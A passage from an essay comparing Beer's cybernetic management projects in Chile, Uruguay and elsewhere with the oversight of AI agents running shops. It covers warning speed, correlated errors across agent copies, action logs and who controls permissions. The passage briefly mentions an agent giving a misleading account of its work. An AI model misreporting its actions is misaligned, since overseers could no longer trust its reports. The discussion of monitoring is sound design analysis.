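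Espejo is right about what the team delivered. Beer had recommended a consultant who could train the whole state sector in the viable system model, but Ganón never needed the consultant for that because URUCIB didn't spread through the government as planned. This doesn't mean the project weakened anyone's independence. Uruguay's autonomous state bodies and local governments already had a good deal of freedom by law. The central bank, for example, could refuse a copy of the president's system and carry on as before.

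### Cyberfilter in companies

After the coup in Chile, Espejo moved to Britain and kept working on Cyberstride. His students at Aston University helped write new versions for microcomputers, called Cyberfilter. In the mid-1980s he founded a company, Syncho, with Beer as its chairman, to develop the software and install it for clients. The clients included Middlesex local authority in England, the plastics division of the German chemical company Hoechst, Hydro Aluminium in Norway and 3M's European business.

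These clients turned out to be more interested in understanding their own structure than in the software. Most were large organizations whose computer departments could write such programs without Syncho. They did want help choosing indicators, and they lacked the skill to analyse the organization as a whole. Syncho therefore left the information systems to its clients and concentrated on advice about structure.

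This is a useful observation from someone who was there, but Espejo's business sold that advice, and the clients he describes chose to hire him. He also doesn't say how long any of them used Cyberfilter, or whether head offices gave up any authority because of the advice, and a company can pay for a diagram of its five functions without changing anything.

### Mexico, Venezuela, Peru and Colombia

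Better information made little difference in Mexico, where Beer spent over a year in the 1980s trying to improve food distribution. According to a summary of Mariátegui's *Beyond Project Cybersyn* (2025), money for the work went to "aviators", a Mexican term for officials who turn up only to collect their pay. Beer concluded that the system was organized to produce corruption. In terms of the law of requisite variety, people had responses available but the wrong reasons for choosing among them, so warning them about a problem did not help if they profited from it.

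In Venezuela, the Cybervenez project collapsed amid an economic crisis and the violent protests of 1989. In Peru, a government research centre drafted plans in the early 1970s for a system like Cybersyn, with help from a Brazilian mathematician who had fled Santiago on the day of the coup. UMBAU describes these plans only as a preliminary project, so they do not show how such a system would have worked.

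Colombia is the most relevant case for how authority is arranged, because people there applied the viable system model itself, in areas such as auditing and education. *Beyond Project Cybersyn* counts this work among the successes. Bula (2004) is more guarded in *Observations on the development of cybernetic ideas in Colombia*. He discusses three projects, particularly one in the National Controller's Office, and describes his accounts as "of failure and success". He adds that the complexity of social processes makes both failure and success hard to judge.

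### Comparing what lasted

A reporting tool counts as having lasted if people still used it after the person who commissioned it left, and an arrangement for autonomy does if local units could still settle their own problems without permission from above. The table applies these criteria to the systems that people actually used.

| System | Who saw the data | Who could act | How fast | Local authority | After its sponsor left |
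|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberstride in Chile | Factories, the state computer company and CORFO | Factory managers, then CORFO | Days, sometimes over two weeks | Promised, but weaker in practice | The coup ended it |
| Telex network in the 1972 strike | Managers and officials | Officials who could send trucks or fuel | Fast enough to redirect trucks | The centre coordinated, but factories also improvised | The coup ended the project |
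| URUCIB in Uruguay | The president and his planning director | The president and his government | Next day for daily figures | Unchanged | It survived, but accounts differ on how long |
| URUCIB in Nicaragua | The presidency | The presidency | Unclear | Unclear | Still in use in 2005 |
| Cyberfilter in companies | Managers | Managers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

These cases might suggest that reporting tools last better than arrangements for autonomy. In Chile the rule that protected the factories broke down in less than two years, while in Uruguay the warning software survived a change of ruling party. A plausible reason is that a president who inherits a reporting system gets information and gives up nothing, while one who inherits a grace period for factories has to put up with not knowing what is wrong.

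But the evidence for this conclusion is thin. URUCIB shows that a reporting tool can last, but it never included anything like the grace period, so it isn't evidence that autonomy can't last. The coup ended both parts of Cybersyn at once, and nothing lasted in Mexico or Venezuela. The software was the part that Espejo's clients valued less. The central bank's legal independence, which is also a form of autonomy, outlasted Sanguinetti's government.

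These cases suggest only that a system tends to last if the people who could end it have a reason to keep it or can't easily end it. URUCIB gave presidents something they wanted, and the law protected Uruguay's autonomous bodies. The Chilean factories had only a rule about whom to notify first, and it relied on the people it restrained to follow it.

Even this rests on a few people's testimony. Ganón directed URUCIB, and the English edition of his book is subtitled "Successfully implementing Stafford Beer's ideas", according to Metaphorum's *URUguay CIBernético*. Espejo directed Cybersyn and then made his living from the model. Mariátegui wrote both the UMBAU essay and *Beyond Project Cybersyn*, so the two don't independently confirm each other. He worked from Beer's papers and interviews with participants, but he says that none of Beer's later projects in the region has received close to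 the attention that Cybersyn has (Mariátegui, 2026). A system's continued use also doesn't show that anyone made better decisions with it.

### Speed and copies

AI agents differ from factories in ways that strengthen some of these lessons and weaken others, most obviously in speed. Ganón says that Cybersyn's full cycle, from a factory's figures to a warning, could take more than two weeks. In two weeks, a cotton mill losing 8 rolls of cloth a day would lose 112, or about a day and a half of normal production. URUCIB showed the president what had happened the day before, but if a shop's agent wrongly cancelled an order every ten minutes around the clock, it would cancel 144 before a next-day warning arrived.

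Next-day reporting can still work for the essential variables, because many of them change more slowly than agents act. The plumbers who buy from a shop don't all leave in one afternoon, so a manager could use a filter like Ciberfiltro to track how many trade customers return, and rely on enforced limits to stop individual actions that can't wait for the next day's report. Sales of the boiler valves would be a poor indicator because the shop sells only four a year, and several months might pass before a drop looked unusual.

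Using copies of the same agent makes a bigger difference than speed. Factories have different machines, staff and managers, so they tend to go wrong in different ways. Suppose each of a chain's six shop managers independently has a 5% chance of dropping the boiler valve from stock by mistake. The chance of all six doing so is about one in 64 million. If six copies of the same agent decide from the same kind of records, and either all make the mistake or none does, the chance is 5%. The average number of shops affected is 0.3 in both cases, but when the copies make the mistake, plumbers can't get the valve from any of the chain's other shops.

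This kind of filter also checks for changes. If agents took over the shops from people, the filter might detect a drop in trade customers in all six at once. But if the agents had run the shops since they opened, the filter would treat the fault as normal. P. J. Harrison, who had helped invent the forecasting method, suggested to Ganón's team that staff should be able to tell the program about changes they expected. A company could do this whenever the developer of its agents releases a new version, so that the filter is more sensitive to a shift at that point.

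Copies are easier to correct, however, because a chain can change the instructions of all six agents in a minute, whereas CORFO had to persuade more than a hundred interventors one at a time. But a bad correction will also reach every shop.

### Reports and logs

An interventor might have given CORFO misleading figures to protect his career. An agent can give a misleading account without any such motive, as in the fruit fly case. But software outside the agent can record each action as it happens, so an organization doesn't have to depend on the agent's account. CORFO, by contrast, knew what a factory had done only if somebody there sent a telex.

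An overseer can see from a log what an agent did, but still has to work out whether it was sensible. Sanguinetti's favourite indicators suggest a way to check. The dairy cooperative recorded milk because farmers delivered it, and the bus companies counted tickets because passengers bought them, so neither figure was anyone's assessment of how well the government was doing. For a shop, similar evidence might come from bank statements, suppliers' invoices and sales to plumbers. An agent could still affect these figures, for instance by offering reckless discounts, but it couldn't change them just by describing its work favourably.

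The Mexican case shows a limit on what any log can achieve. If a company rewards a manager only for the number of projects her agents complete, she has little reason to look in the log for evidence that half of those projects were worthless.

In *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, Medina (2015) draws five lessons from Cybersyn for algorithmic regulation, the use of data and software to govern what people do. The lessons are that the state matters, older technologies have value, privacy protection prevents abuse and preserves freedom, algorithms should be transparent, and designing technology and social arrangements together works better than looking for a technical fix. She acknowledges that parts of her argument are speculative, since nobody knows how Cybersyn would have worked in the long term.

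Her lesson about older technology applies easily to agents. A slow telex line was good enough for a president's daily figures, and a payment card with a weekly cap may protect a shop's cash better than a sophisticated monitor. Her lesson about privacy is harder to apply, because a complete log of an agent's work also records what the staff asked it to do, and when. A company that logs everything to oversee its agents will also be watching its employees. Transparency could offset part of this, because shop managers who know which events trigger an alert to head office can object to a rule that reports too much.

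### Who can change the permissions

An organization can change an agent's permissions immediately, a power CORFO never had over a factory. This helps oversight because a company that discovers a fault can stop every affected agent within a minute.

But it also makes local autonomy easier to remove. A Chilean factory had some independence because it was far from Santiago and its figures arrived late. If a shop manager relies on agents to set prices and order stock, and head office controls their permissions, head office can take over those decisions without visiting the shop or persuading anyone there. The agents' logs, like the factories' figures, will probably go to the centre first unless somebody designs the system otherwise.

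Software could enforce the grace period that people in Chile were supposed to observe voluntarily. For example, the chain could keep each shop's log closed to head office for 48 hours, except when a fault might flood a customer's home. In ordinary cases, it could also require the shop manager's consent before head office changes her agents' permissions. Someone at head office would probably still be technically able to override both rules, so adding them to the manager's contract would strengthen the protection. Medina's point that the state matters applies here, because a law can restrain the people at the top of an organization as well as those below them.
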